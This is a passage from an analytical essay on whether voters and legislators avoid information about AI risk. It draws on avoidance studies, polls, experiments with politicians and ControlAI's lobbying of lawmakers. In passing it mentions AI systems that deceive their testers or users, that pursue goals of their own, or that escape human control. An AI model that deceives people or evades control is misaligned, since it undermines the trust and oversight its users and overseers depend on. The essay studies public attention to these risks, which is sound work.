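The evidence on ability to act comes from the melanoma test and the list of protective measures. The melanoma families were self-selected, and the list failed to reduce refusals overall, so I put little weight on the idea that people will accept bad news about AI once they know of a remedy. It is more plausible that a remedy helps them take in and remember what they have heard. A legislator on the right committee can act on a worrying test result, as Gherzi and colleagues' active traders could act on a falling market. We might therefore expect her to pay closer attention to bad news than her voters do, unless acting would mean giving up something she wants to keep.

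How people avoid bad news depends partly on how clear it is. A person cannot argue with a positive test for Huntington's or an overdrawn account, so her main defence is not to look. Most information about AI risk is open to dispute, so she can read it and stay comfortable by dismissing it, like the man in the previous section who decided that a test must have been unrealistic. I therefore expect few outright refusals and more dismissal and forgetting, just as far more of the Indian participants failed to recall the pollution figure than declined to see it. A study of AI that counted only refusals would miss most of this avoidance. But it would be just as easy to count too much as avoidance, because people also dismiss weak evidence for good reasons and forget technical details without any motive.

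Researchers could also check who avoids information about AI risk. If people respond to AI risk as investors do to a falling market, avoidance should be highest among those who have just heard bad news and expect more. If they respond as people do to air pollution in Balietti and colleagues' model, avoidance should be highest among those who assume AI is safe, and worried people should be glad to read more. To find out which pattern holds, researchers could ask people how dangerous they think AI is before offering them a report about it.

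Vanguard's customers checked their accounts less after small losses but resumed checking after very large ones, and logins rose by about 4 percent with each extra front-page article about the stock market. A public that behaved like this would pay close attention to an AI disaster but would be more likely to neglect a long run of moderately bad news, such as a series of test results that each looked slightly worse than the last.

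## Do citizens avoid information about AI risk?

Most citizens can do little about AI risk by themselves, so they depend on the government to deal with it. In *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance* (2012), Steven Shepherd and Aaron Kay argue that this dependence can lead people to avoid information. Their experiments were about energy and the economy, but a citizen reading about AI is in a position more like their participants' than a patient's or an investor's.

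### When an issue seems too complicated

Shepherd and Kay propose a chain of four steps. A person finds a public issue too complicated to understand. She feels that she can't deal with it herself and must depend on the government. Doubting someone you depend on is uncomfortable, so she comes to trust the government more. She then avoids learning about the issue because what she learned might spoil her trust that someone competent is in charge, rather than because she dreads the danger itself. Since she has learned nothing, the issue still seems complicated and the chain can start again.

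The first two studies tested the early steps on Canadian students. In one, 48 students read about two obscure ways of producing energy, either in plain words or in technical jargon. Those who read the jargon trusted Canada's energy agencies more to manage the technology (6.3 versus 5.4 on a nine-point scale). This is odd if trust reflects a judgement of competence, since a more complicated technology should be harder to manage. In the other study, 46 students read about a more familiar fuel and also rated how well various pictures captured the relationship between the government and the public. Those who read the jargon gave pictures of dependence higher ratings than those who read plain words, and students who rated these pictures highly tended to trust the government more.

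The third study tested avoidance in 163 Americans, who first rated how complicated they found the management of natural resources. Shepherd and Kay then told some of them that the United States had 40 years of recoverable oil left, and told the others 240 years. Everyone then rated statements such as "I would rather not know just how bad it is". In the 40-year group, people who found the subject more complicated were keener to avoid it. In the 240-year group, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. If people avoided complicated subjects only out of boredom, the link should have appeared in both groups.

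Shepherd and Kay ran their fourth study in early 2011, when the United States was still recovering from a recession. They gave 197 Americans an explanation of how the economy works, taken either from a readable blog or from a book chapter that described the economy as a complex, nonlinear system. Participants then rated their interest in nine articles from the titles alone, believing that their ratings would affect which one they might have to read. Three titles suggested good news, three suggested bad news and three were ambiguous.

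After the simple explanation, people who felt more affected by the recession were more interested in the bad-news and ambiguous articles. After the complicated explanation, this extra interest disappeared for those articles but remained for the good-news ones, so these people had not lost interest in the economy as a whole.

But among people who felt less affected by the recession, the complicated explanation made them want to read the bad-news articles more. Complexity therefore changed who avoided bad news, and the study gives no reason to think it would make a population as a whole avoid more of it.

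The fifth study tested the whole chain of effects on 58 Canadians during the recession. Participants who read the complicated explanation ticked an average of 5.1 out of 18 things they could do to get through the recession, such as growing food or walking dogs for money, compared with 7.2 for the others. They also felt more dependent on the government, trusted it more and were keener to avoid economic news, scoring an average of 3.1 for avoidance on a seven-point scale, against 2.4 in the other group. Both scores were below the scale's midpoint of 4, so even the people who read the complicated explanation leaned, on average, towards wanting to know.

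These results deserve some caution. Three of the five studies had fewer than 60 participants, and several of the key differences were only just statistically significant, which makes it more likely that some were due to chance. Shepherd and Kay randomly chose who read the complicated texts, so they have good evidence that complexity caused the changes they saw. The evidence that dependence, trust and avoidance affect one another is weaker, because it rests on correlations between answers that people gave within a few minutes of each other. A placid person might trust the government and ignore economic news without either causing the other. Shepherd and Kay also point out that they did not follow anyone over time, so they could not see whether avoidance keeps people ignorant.

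Many people feel uninformed about AI. In a March 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 34 percent of American adults felt they knew "just some" about it and 19 percent felt they knew hardly anything. The share who felt they knew a great deal or a good amount was 45 percent, compared with 47 percent almost a year earlier, so people felt no better informed than before. They may have been avoiding the subject, or it may have been changing as fast as they could learn about it.

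Trust in the government is much less common. According to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63 percent of registered voters lack faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, and this figure has hardly changed since 2023. Protecting their faith in the government would therefore give most American voters little reason to avoid information about AI.

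This does not rule the theory out. In the fifth study, people who had read the complicated text rated their trust in the government at 4.9 out of 9 on average, slightly below the midpoint, yet they still avoided information more than the other group did. The theory requires that people who find AI baffling trust the government more than other people do. Pollsters could check this by asking the same respondents how well they understand AI, how much they trust the government to manage it, and whether they would like to read more about it. They might also ask about trust in AI companies and scientists, since people who find AI baffling could decide to rely on them.

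The fourth study also complicates the idea, supported by the records of investors' logins, that people avoid information more when they have more at stake. In that study, people with more at stake were more willing to read bad news about the economy, provided they felt they understood it. A bookkeeper may be more willing to find out how long her job will last if she has read a plain account of what AI can do in it than if she has read only about benchmarks and scaling curves.

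### Pessimism aversion

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now leads Microsoft's work on AI, describes another kind of avoidance in his book *The Coming Wave* (2023). He calls it pessimism aversion, the tendency to ignore or play down accounts of the future that seem too dark. He thinks it is especially common among elites, including people in the technology industry. Many of these people understand AI well, so Shepherd and Kay's chain, which begins with feeling out of one's depth, would not explain their avoidance.

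Christian Montag and colleagues turned Suleyman's observation into a questionnaire, described in *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025). They define AI pessimism aversion as an overly optimistic view of AI's benefits that comes from neglecting its potential dangers, and measured it in an international sample of 543 people. Scores overlapped strongly with answers to single questions about how positive and how negative participants felt about AI.

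That overlap makes it doubtful that the questionnaire measures avoidance. A radiologist might read safety reports for years and conclude that the dangers are manageable, while her neighbour closes any article with the word "risk" in the title. Both might agree that AI will do far more good than harm, and a questionnaire about their opinions would give them similar scores even though only the neighbour is avoiding information. A researcher could not call the radiologist overly optimistic without knowing how dangerous AI is, and experts disagree about that.

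Montag and colleagues' other results don't settle the matter. People who felt in control of their own lives tended to have more positive attitudes to AI, and pessimism aversion statistically accounted for part of this link. But in Shepherd and Kay's fifth study, people avoided more when they felt helpless, so if the questionnaire measured the same kind of avoidance, we would expect people who feel in control to score lower on it. Montag and colleagues were also surprised that pessimism aversion was more or less unrelated to a general dislike of risk, because they had thought cautious people might be less inclined to neglect AI's dangers.

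The questionnaire could still help predict who avoids information. In Balietti and colleagues' model of air pollution, people avoid information when they have a comfortable belief to protect, and people who score high on pessimism aversion have a comfortable belief about AI. Researchers could give people the questionnaire and, some weeks later, offer them a report on AI risk. If high scorers turned down the report more often than other people who said they liked AI equally well, the questionnaire would be measuring more than a favourable attitude. If they didn't, the single questions about liking AI would predict avoidance just as well.

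### People who avoid the news in general

Many people avoid the news in general. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at the University of Oxford reported in 2026 that 42 percent of the people it surveyed sometimes or often avoided the news, up from 29 percent in 2017. Over the years, people have told the institute that the news lowers their mood, that there is too much of it, that it focuses too much on politics and war, and that they can do nothing with what they learn.

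Only some of these reasons amount to aversion. People who skip the news because it makes them miserable are avoiding information in the sense used here, but those who find there is too much of it may just be saving time, which is closer to rational ignorance. People who skip the news because they can do nothing with it could belong to either group, since useless information is worth neither the effort of reading it nor the distress.

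AI is unlikely to have caused much of the increase. The institute's figure had already reached 38 percent in its 2022 survey, several months before ChatGPT was released. But avoiding the news in general still affects what people learn about AI. Someone who stopped watching the evening news because of a war will also miss a report about an AI system that deceived its testers. She doesn't know the report exists, so she isn't avoiding it, and a less frightening report on AI wouldn't reach her either. She might still hear about it from a colleague or a programme she watches for other reasons.

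### Worried about AI, but voting on other things

Most Americans think AI is developing too quickly, which we might not expect if they were successfully avoiding bad news about it. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports on a poll of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026 by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives almost the same figure for February, and the Fox News poll, which asked registered voters about the use of AI, found a similar share.

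| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Labow | 64% | About 25% | 8% | Not reported |
| Fox News | About 60% | About 30% | 6% | Not reported |

In Pew Research Center's poll, 16 percent of respondents were not sure. Smaller shares said "about right" and "too slow" than in the other two polls, but the share who said "too fast" was no lower. Although the polls differ in other ways, this suggests that worry about the pace of AI is a fairly settled opinion and not just an answer people give because a pollster wants one.

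People who worry about AI have evidently received some bad news about it, or imagined some, but they may not want the details. A person may gather from headlines that AI is moving dangerously fast and still read none of the reports on the subject, just as some Vanguard customers did not check their accounts after the market fell. If people treat AI as those investors treated bad news, the likely avoiders are among the 64 percent who are worried, but if Balietti and colleagues' model applies, they are among the third or so who think the pace is about right or too slow.

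Worry about AI has not made it a leading election issue. A second AP-NORC poll interviewed 1,119 adults on October 8–12, shortly before the congressional elections (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). Eighty-five percent named the economy among the most important issues for their vote, 84 percent the cost of living, 69 percent health care, 64 percent the war with Iran and 35 percent AI. These figures may cover only registered voters, because EconoTimes' *Poll Finds Economy and Cost of Living Tie as Top Midterm Issues* (2026) gives 83 percent for the economy among all adults in the same poll. Pew Research Center similarly found that 84 percent of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote (Hartig, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026).

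The figure of 35 percent probably overstates how readily AI comes to mind, because people could name several issues and the question mentioned AI. AI would likely get a much smaller share if voters had to choose a single issue. According to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters in the November election said the economy was the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten said the state of democracy. All other issues combined accounted for the remaining three in ten or so.

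Avoidance, rational ignorance and competing worries could each explain the gap between 64 and 35 percent. People who are worried about AI may rank it low because they can't bear to think about it. They may also be rationally ignorant, since a few headlines can convince someone that AI is moving too fast without giving her a reason to read further. Or they may have more pressing worries, as a family that can't pay for groceries has good reason to vote on prices even if it has read everything about AI. The three explanations make different predictions about situations that the polls did not cover.

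| Explanation | Why AI ranks low | If someone offers a free one-minute summary | If prices stop rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Thinking about AI is unpleasant | Many decline, especially if they expect bad news | AI stays low |
| Rational ignorance | Learning takes effort and one vote changes little | Most accept | AI stays low |
| Competing worries | Other problems are more pressing | Most accept if they have a minute | AI rises |

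Polls repeated over several years could show whether AI moves up the list when economic worries fade. They could not distinguish avoidance from rational ignorance, because both have the same entry in the last column. Distinguishing them requires offering people the summary.

Voters may also disregard AI because it doesn't help them choose between the parties. Labow reports that 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats to handle AI better and 21 percent trusted the Republicans, while 39 percent said neither party would do a good job. Only 31 percent approved of President Trump's handling of it. On health care costs, by contrast, EconoTimes cites a September poll by KFF, a health policy organisation, which found that 42 percent of registered voters trusted the Democrats and 22 percent trusted the Republicans. A voter who cares equally about both subjects has more reason to vote on health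 care. The 35 percent may therefore reflect voters' views of the parties as much as their attention to AI.

People express opinions about AI policy when pollsters ask. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University that EconoTimes also cites, 91 percent of adults said guardrails for AI were important, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Seventy-two percent opposed building an AI data centre in their community. People can support safety standards in general without knowing much about AI, so these answers are compatible with respondents having read nothing about the risks. But they count against the idea that people avoid thinking about the subject altogether.

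### What happens when people receive the information

Several researchers have shown people information about AI risk and measured their responses. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Some participants read headlines about AI as a possible catastrophe for humanity, while others read about its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout.

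The experiments suggest that many people accept frightening news about AI when it reaches them. If people defended themselves strongly against such news, the catastrophic headlines should have had little effect or even the opposite one. But a headline takes seconds to read, and it is easy to express concern straight afterwards. People may also forget what they read, as some did in the air pollution study, so a follow-up after a week would be a harder test.

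Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave Americans forecasts that AI would transform the labour market, and varied how soon this would happen. Nearer dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but had little effect on when they expected job losses to happen or which government policies they supported.

Someone who becomes more anxious without changing her forecast might be engaging in motivated reasoning, dismissing the news to protect herself. She might instead reasonably doubt anyone who claims to know when AI will transform the economy. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving people forecasts that were better or worse than they expected, from equally credible sources. A sceptic would discount both, while someone protecting herself would accept the good news and question the bad.

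*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a March 2026 event at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, presented the case for alarm for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and others. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

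Before and after the event, attendees chose a range for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whom Kestin and Soares could match across both surveys, the median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, or from 50 to 70 percent using midpoints. The average rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of people did not change their answer. The median moved so far because the answer choices in the middle of the scale were 20 points apart.

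People who knew less about the subject changed their minds more.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The newcomers did not ignore what they heard. They also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 on a five-point scale. But there were only 15 of them, and some may have felt social pressure to agree with the speaker after listening for an hour. Experts may have changed their estimates less because they had already heard the arguments. The two who lowered their estimates are too few to show a trend.

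The audience had chosen to come to an event with "Everyone Dies" in its title, so their answers are weak evidence about people who would rather not hear such things. Even before the talk, 93 percent of the matched attendees agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 national poll. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. Some probably didn't bother to fill in the same form twice, but this group would also include anyone who found the talk unbearable and left early.

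The makeup of the audience is weak evidence about who seeks out information on AI risk. These people already thought the danger was high and came to hear more about it, as Balietti and colleagues' model would predict. They may also have come to hear an author confirm what they already believed. Kestin and Soares did not survey people who saw the advertisement and stayed home, so we can't tell whether worry made people more likely to come.

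### An experiment that offers a choice

These three studies measured what people did with information after receiving it. To measure avoidance directly, researchers would have to let people choose whether to see the information and rule out other reasons for skipping it. Shepherd and Kay's article ratings and the air pollution study provide most of the methods needed to do this.

Some weeks before offering any information, the researchers would ask participants how dangerous they think AI is, how well they understand it, how much they trust the government to manage it and how much they have at stake. The delay would keep these questions from reminding people of the danger just before they chose. The researchers would then offer each participant a one-page summary of a real assessment, for instance of how soon AI could do most of the work in their occupation. Anyone who declined would read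 a dull page of the same length on another subject. Since declining would save no time, rational ignorance would be a poor explanation for it.

Some people would decline to read the summary because AI bores them. To allow for this, the researchers could vary whether the summary's title signaled good or bad news, and repeat the comparison with another public danger, such as unsafe food. Suppose the results looked like this.

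| Share who decline | Good news promised | Bad news promised | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 18% | 8 points |
| Unsafe food | 10% | 13% | 3 points |

In this invented example, boredom could explain why 10 percent of people decline good news about AI. The extra 8 points for bad news would suggest an aversion to bad news, and 5 of those points would be specific to AI. Some of that aversion might be scepticism, because people may think that alarming articles about AI are more exaggerated than alarming articles about food. The researchers could check this by offering other participants an assessment from a source those participants trust, with a title that doesn't reveal the result.

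If 8 percent of people declined, as in the Indian study, the experiment would need roughly 900 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 12 percent. Shepherd and Kay's fourth study had 197 people in all. The researchers could learn more from each participant by copying the lottery in the air pollution study, which showed the figure to some people who had asked not to see it. They could then pay everyone for accurate recall a week later and compare the results for people who had wanted the summary and people who had not.

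One more variation would test the claim that even faint unease leads citizens to avoid information when they have little influence. The researchers could give real money to groups of three and groups of a thousand, and have each group vote on which of several AI safety projects to fund. Participants could read the summary to help them choose. Reading it would take the same time either way, but a single vote would hardly ever decide the result in a larger group. If unease drives avoidance, more people in the larger groups should decline the summary, and the increase should be greatest when they expect bad news.

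## Do legislators avoid information about AI risk, or has it not reached them?

Legislators have more influence over the law than voters do, so it should take much more dread to make them avoid information about AI risk. But unlike most voters, they have reason to resist such information because they must defend positions they have taken in public, and because voters may blame them for ignoring a danger they knew about. They are also short of time, so a legislator's ignorance of AI risk may only mean that the information hasn't reached them.

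Experiments on politicians mostly concern everyday matters such as schools, taxes and care for the elderly. They are still relevant to AI risk because they show whether politicians refuse information they are offered, and whether they read it fairly once they have it.

### Councillors who looked but misread

In November 2014, researchers emailed a survey to all 2,445 members of Denmark's city councils, and 954 replied. The councils run schools, roads and care for the elderly, and their parties have argued for decades about how much of this work private companies should do. In one question, councillors saw the numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied parents at two schools and had to say which school did better. To answer, they had to turn the numbers into percentages, which came to 84 percent satisfied at one school and 75 percent at the other. A similar question compared two suppliers of road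 maintenance.

When the tables labelled the suppliers only as A and B, about three quarters of councillors answered correctly, whatever their politics. Other councillors saw the same numbers with one supplier marked as public and the other as private. In this group, 84 to 98 percent of those whose views the numbers most strongly supported answered correctly, compared with 38 to 61 percent of those whose views the numbers most strongly contradicted. Guessing would have produced about 50 percent correct answers.

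The researchers expected more evidence to be harder to misread, so they also showed councillors one, three or five rows of figures on recovery from injuries, all favouring the same provider. When the private provider did better, the gap in accuracy between its strongest supporters and opponents grew from 28 to 50 percentage points as the number of rows increased, mainly because the supporters became more accurate. When the public provider did better, the pattern was similar but could have been due to chance. At the least, the extra evidence did not help councillors correctly read results they disliked.

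A further experiment tested whether having to explain oneself is a better remedy. In it, 889 councillors and a sample of ordinary Danes judged two suppliers of care for the elderly. Some people in each group knew beforehand that they would have to write an argument to persuade someone who disagreed. The table gives the estimated share who answered correctly.

| | Evidence contradicts their views | Evidence supports their views | Gap in points |
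|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors | 57% | 92% | 35 |
| Councillors who must justify their answer | 44% | 98% | 54 |
| Public | 32% | 83% | 51 |
| Public who must justify their answer | 47% | 81% | 34 |

Having to justify their answers made councillors more biased. It seemed to make the public less biased, although that result was only marginally significant. Only councillors who had been in office for at least five years became more biased, while those first elected the year before showed no change. Experienced councillors tended to cite the satisfaction figures when these suited them and to raise other matters, such as staff training, when they did not.

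Most of these councillors did not avoid information. In 2016, the researchers gave 718 councillors ten boxes of facts about a public and a private school. Councillors had to click on a box to read it and could stop at any time, but 72 percent opened all ten. Those who would have to justify their verdict opened no more boxes than the others but spent 21 percent longer reading them. Having to justify a verdict therefore made councillors read more carefully, although it made them read less fairly in another experiment.

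Some of the apparent bias may have been caution, since a councillor who has watched private care homes fail could reasonably doubt that one table outweighs her experience. But the councillors only had to say which supplier did better according to the table. Their answers also had no consequences, so some councillors may have used them to express an opinion, and they might take more care over a real contract.

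If legislators treat AI in the same way, attendance at briefings will be a poor measure of how well informed they are. A senator who has campaigned against regulating AI could read an entire safety report and come away more confident that she was right. Public hearings, where she has to defend her position in front of opponents, might make this worse.

### Politicians who wanted to know

In other experiments, politicians sought information out. In October 2021, a month before Denmark's local elections, researchers emailed 6,281 candidates a link to a short report about their region. The report covered either public schools or climate change, and the email described its contents as statistics, public opinion, party positions or media coverage. About 25 percent of candidates clicked the link within two weeks, a high rate for an unsolicited email during a campaign.

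Of the candidates, 26.9 percent clicked when the email offered statistics and 26.5 percent when it offered public opinion, compared with 24.4 percent for party positions and 23.2 percent for media coverage. Only the difference between statistics and media coverage was statistically significant. The researchers had expected candidates to be most curious about their rivals. In follow-up interviews, politicians said they needed statistics to find out whether a problem citizens complained about was real, although a few admitted to being more critical of figures that did not support their position.

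The emails did not reveal whether the news was good or bad, so this experiment could not detect an aversion to bad news. Fewer candidates clicked on the climate report than on the schools report (23.4 versus 27.2 percent). Some may have found the climate a gloomier subject, but candidates also had more use for the schools report, because Danish councils have sole responsibility for schools and only a share of climate policy.

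In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) gave 764 municipal officials in Brazil, about half of them mayors, lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. The officials could keep the tickets or spend some of them to learn what a study had found about early childhood programmes. On average, they were willing to spend tickets worth about $36. Officials who saw a result moved their own estimates towards it, and moved them further when the study was large. About a quarter did not change their estimates, but the researchers found little sign that officials resisted results that disappointed them or contradicted what they already thought.

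Hjort and colleagues also invited a randomly chosen group of mayors at a convention to a 45-minute talk on research about reminder letters to taxpayers. The mayors could attend other sessions or meet other politicians instead, and 37.9 percent of those invited came. Fifteen to 24 months later, 32 percent of municipalities in the uninvited group were sending such letters. Attending the talk raised the probability that a municipality sent them by 10 percentage points.

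*What politicians do not know can hurt you* (Jablonski, 2023) reports experiments that Jablonski and Brigitte Seim ran with 460 elected politicians in Malawi, 70 percent of the country's total. Some of the politicians received information about school needs, foreign aid and voting patterns before they made real spending decisions. Those who received it were more likely to direct money to needy schools and to schools that donors had neglected.

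The Danish and Brazilian results are compatible if politicians welcome information that helps them do what they already want. In Brazil, a mayor could expect more revenue from a reminder letter, and hardly anyone had campaigned against sending one. The Danish tables dealt with one of the main disputes between the parties. News that AI might escape human control resembles neither case, because it offers a legislator no easy gain and, in many places, her party has not yet taken a position on it.

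In the experiment closest to this subject, Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff worked with a think tank in late 2021 to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators about AI. They randomly assigned each legislator one of six messages and recorded who clicked on a link or signed up for a webinar (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, and others gave neutral facts. Legislators who received a story were 30 percent more likely to engage than those who received only basic details about the think tank, and those who received facts were equally likely to engage as those who received a story.

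Messages about the social and ethical harms of AI interested legislators in both parties as much as messages about the economy and competition with China, which suggests that legislators were not avoiding bad news about AI. Legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI were more likely to engage, as we would expect if they lacked information and wanted it. Engagement was also much higher in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, so lack of time probably kept many other legislators from engaging.

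But a wrongful arrest is a limited harm that a state can legislate against, and Schiff and Schiff describe no message about AI escaping human control. They also sent the emails a year before ChatGPT was released, when few legislators had taken a position on AI that they would have to defend.

### How much attention legislators pay

By mid-2026, 40 members of the US Congress, about 7 percent, had publicly discussed either artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, or the danger of losing control of AI. Only a handful had done so by early 2023. The figure comes from the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that wants Congress to take these subjects seriously. If the handful was five members, the number has doubled about every 13 months. The group's supporters have reported a doubling time of about five and a half months, but that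 can't have held for the whole period, because the number would now exceed the size of Congress.

The AI Policy Network also helps produce the remarks it counts. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Jill Tokuda asking Mark Beall, a witness and the network's president of government affairs, whether a country could lose control of its AI and leave an independent system for the world to contain. At the same hearing, Representative Dusty Johnson said he suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". Because the network prompts some of the remarks, its count is a poor measure of how many legislators came to the subject by themselves. Still, Tokuda and Johnson responded to frightening testimony by asking for more detail or calling for urgency, which is some evidence against avoidance.

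*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from Rep. Min's office, describes a House roundtable where Beall also spoke. Representative Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked the experts whether the race to build AI meant that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Another speaker replied that he did not think AI would kill us. Crane raised the worst possibility himself, but legislators who dreaded the topic might not have attended.

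A different method gives a lower number. For *What Washington says about AGI*, one person used an AI model to search for every member's public statements and another to score them, and found about 20 members who took AGI seriously. A third of those listed worried mainly or only about losing a race with China, so members who discuss AGI are not necessarily discussing its dangers. The scoring was also generous, since the list includes a congressman quoted as saying only that AI would be among the most consequential technologies of the century. The search found no substantial statements about AI from 151 members.

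NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* found enough material to classify only 256 members as positive, negative or somewhere in between. The journalist emailed every member to check, and 48 agreed to an interview or sent a statement.

None of these counts measures what legislators know. A member may have read a lot about AI and said nothing because her voters care more about prices, and another may repeat a line that a lobbyist gave her. The counts are better at showing which disputes are forming. NOTUS found that attitudes to AI in general were strikingly partisan, while *What Washington says about AGI* found no clear difference between the parties in how seriously members took AGI. The Danish results suggest that legislators will misread evidence about AI more often as their parties take positions on it, so a briefing may be more useful now than in a few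 years.

Congress's attention to AI seems to rise after striking events and then fall. In 2023 and 2024, the Senate held three briefings on AI for all senators and nine closed forums. Interest then faded until Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos, that it considered too dangerous to release, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. In September 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) found both parties proposing policies after a series of cyber incidents raised fears that developers were losing control of their models. The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Vanguard's customers similarly returned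 to their accounts after very large losses, but legislators who were merely busy would follow the same pattern, since a crisis gives them a reason to put other work aside.

### A campaign in the British Parliament

ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, has perhaps briefed more legislators on the worst risks of AI than anyone else. Its advisers email parliamentarians they have never met, explain the risk of human extinction and ask them to sign a statement. It notes that AI scientists and company leaders want the risk of extinction to be a global priority, says that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the strategy, reports in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that the group had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers by February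 2026 and that 112 had backed the campaign.

Some of the 112 supporters never had a briefing, so those numbers don't show that three quarters of lawmakers agreed once they had heard the case. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a later analysis by lgonza, puts the number of supporters at 125 by May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. About 48.5 percent of the parliamentarians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would yield about 78 signatures, so more than 40 people must have signed by email or before their meeting began. The analysis is not independent either. Two members of a community that ControlAI staff helped to found wrote it, and they argue that the group deserves more funding.

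A rate of 48.5 percent is still high for a statement containing the word "extinction". García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that when ControlAI first showed the statement to MPs and their staff, they predicted nobody would sign it. She gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and the rest to their staff. Many were surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users, no engineer has programmed it to. Someone who had been avoiding the subject might also be surprised, but would be less likely to accept the meeting and then sign the statement.

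The first ten supporters were the hardest to find. García Martínez recalls that after the campaign reached 40 or 50, supporters began to introduce their colleagues and meetings became easier to get. Legislators seem to have worried about looking foolish, but less once others had joined. One interrupted her to ask what he or she could do, adding, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." She now mentions possible actions earlier, so that the problem does not feel discouraging or irrelevant. Her experience fits the idea that people engage more readily with a danger when they can do something about it, although she did not compare mentioning actions early with mentioning them late.

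All these figures describe people who agreed to a meeting or signed without one. To measure avoidance, we would need to know how many parliamentarians received ControlAI's emails and did not reply, and why. Of the 125 supporters, 93 sit at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so roughly one MP in 14 had signed. The remaining MPs could include some who found the subject too frightening, some who thought it absurd, and some who never saw the email because an assistant deleted it.

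The campaign has since spread. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, reports that the idea is gaining ground among politicians in London, where Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, is leading the effort. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, counts 279 lawmakers briefed across several countries by March, along with more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. In most of those offices, though, the group met only staff. lgonza reports that it has met 18 members of Congress, so much of what it says may never reach the members who vote.

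### What state committees left out

Many American states have set up committees to study AI and advise on laws. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, examined all 18 committee reports they could find, published between 2020 and 2025. They compared the risks in these reports with those in the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue drawn from 65 documents, most of them academic. The table gives the share of committee reports and the share of repository documents that mentioned each risk.

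| Risk | State reports | Research literature |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 61% | 70% |
| Misinformation | 44% | 46% |
| People relying on AI too much | 27% | 32% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 13% | 57% |
| AI pursuing its own goals, in conflict with human ones | 0% | 48% |

The reports also covered benefits in more depth than risks, and on agriculture they described only benefits. The committees had instructions to look for benefits. Eleven of the 18 set out to promote economic growth, and ten to improve government services. The imbalance may therefore reflect those instructions rather than a reluctance to think about what might go wrong.

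The committees wrote about bias and misinformation nearly as often as researchers did, and neither is a pleasant subject, so a general dislike of bad news can't explain why the committees never mentioned an AI with its own goals. Members may have considered the idea too speculative or a matter for the federal government, or they may never have heard a witness describe it. Many of the reports date from 2023 and 2024, when there was less evidence of AI systems deceiving people than there is now.

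The comparison also exaggerates the gap. The documents in the repository exist to classify AI risks, so they list more of them than a state's plan for using AI would, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge. Most of these researchers are academics who study how people interact with computers, and one works at the Center for Democracy & Technology, which campaigns on technology policy. They conclude that their field should have more influence on policy, but their own concerns are mainly social, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the neglect of rogue AI in particular.

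### Unaware, attentive or unconvinced

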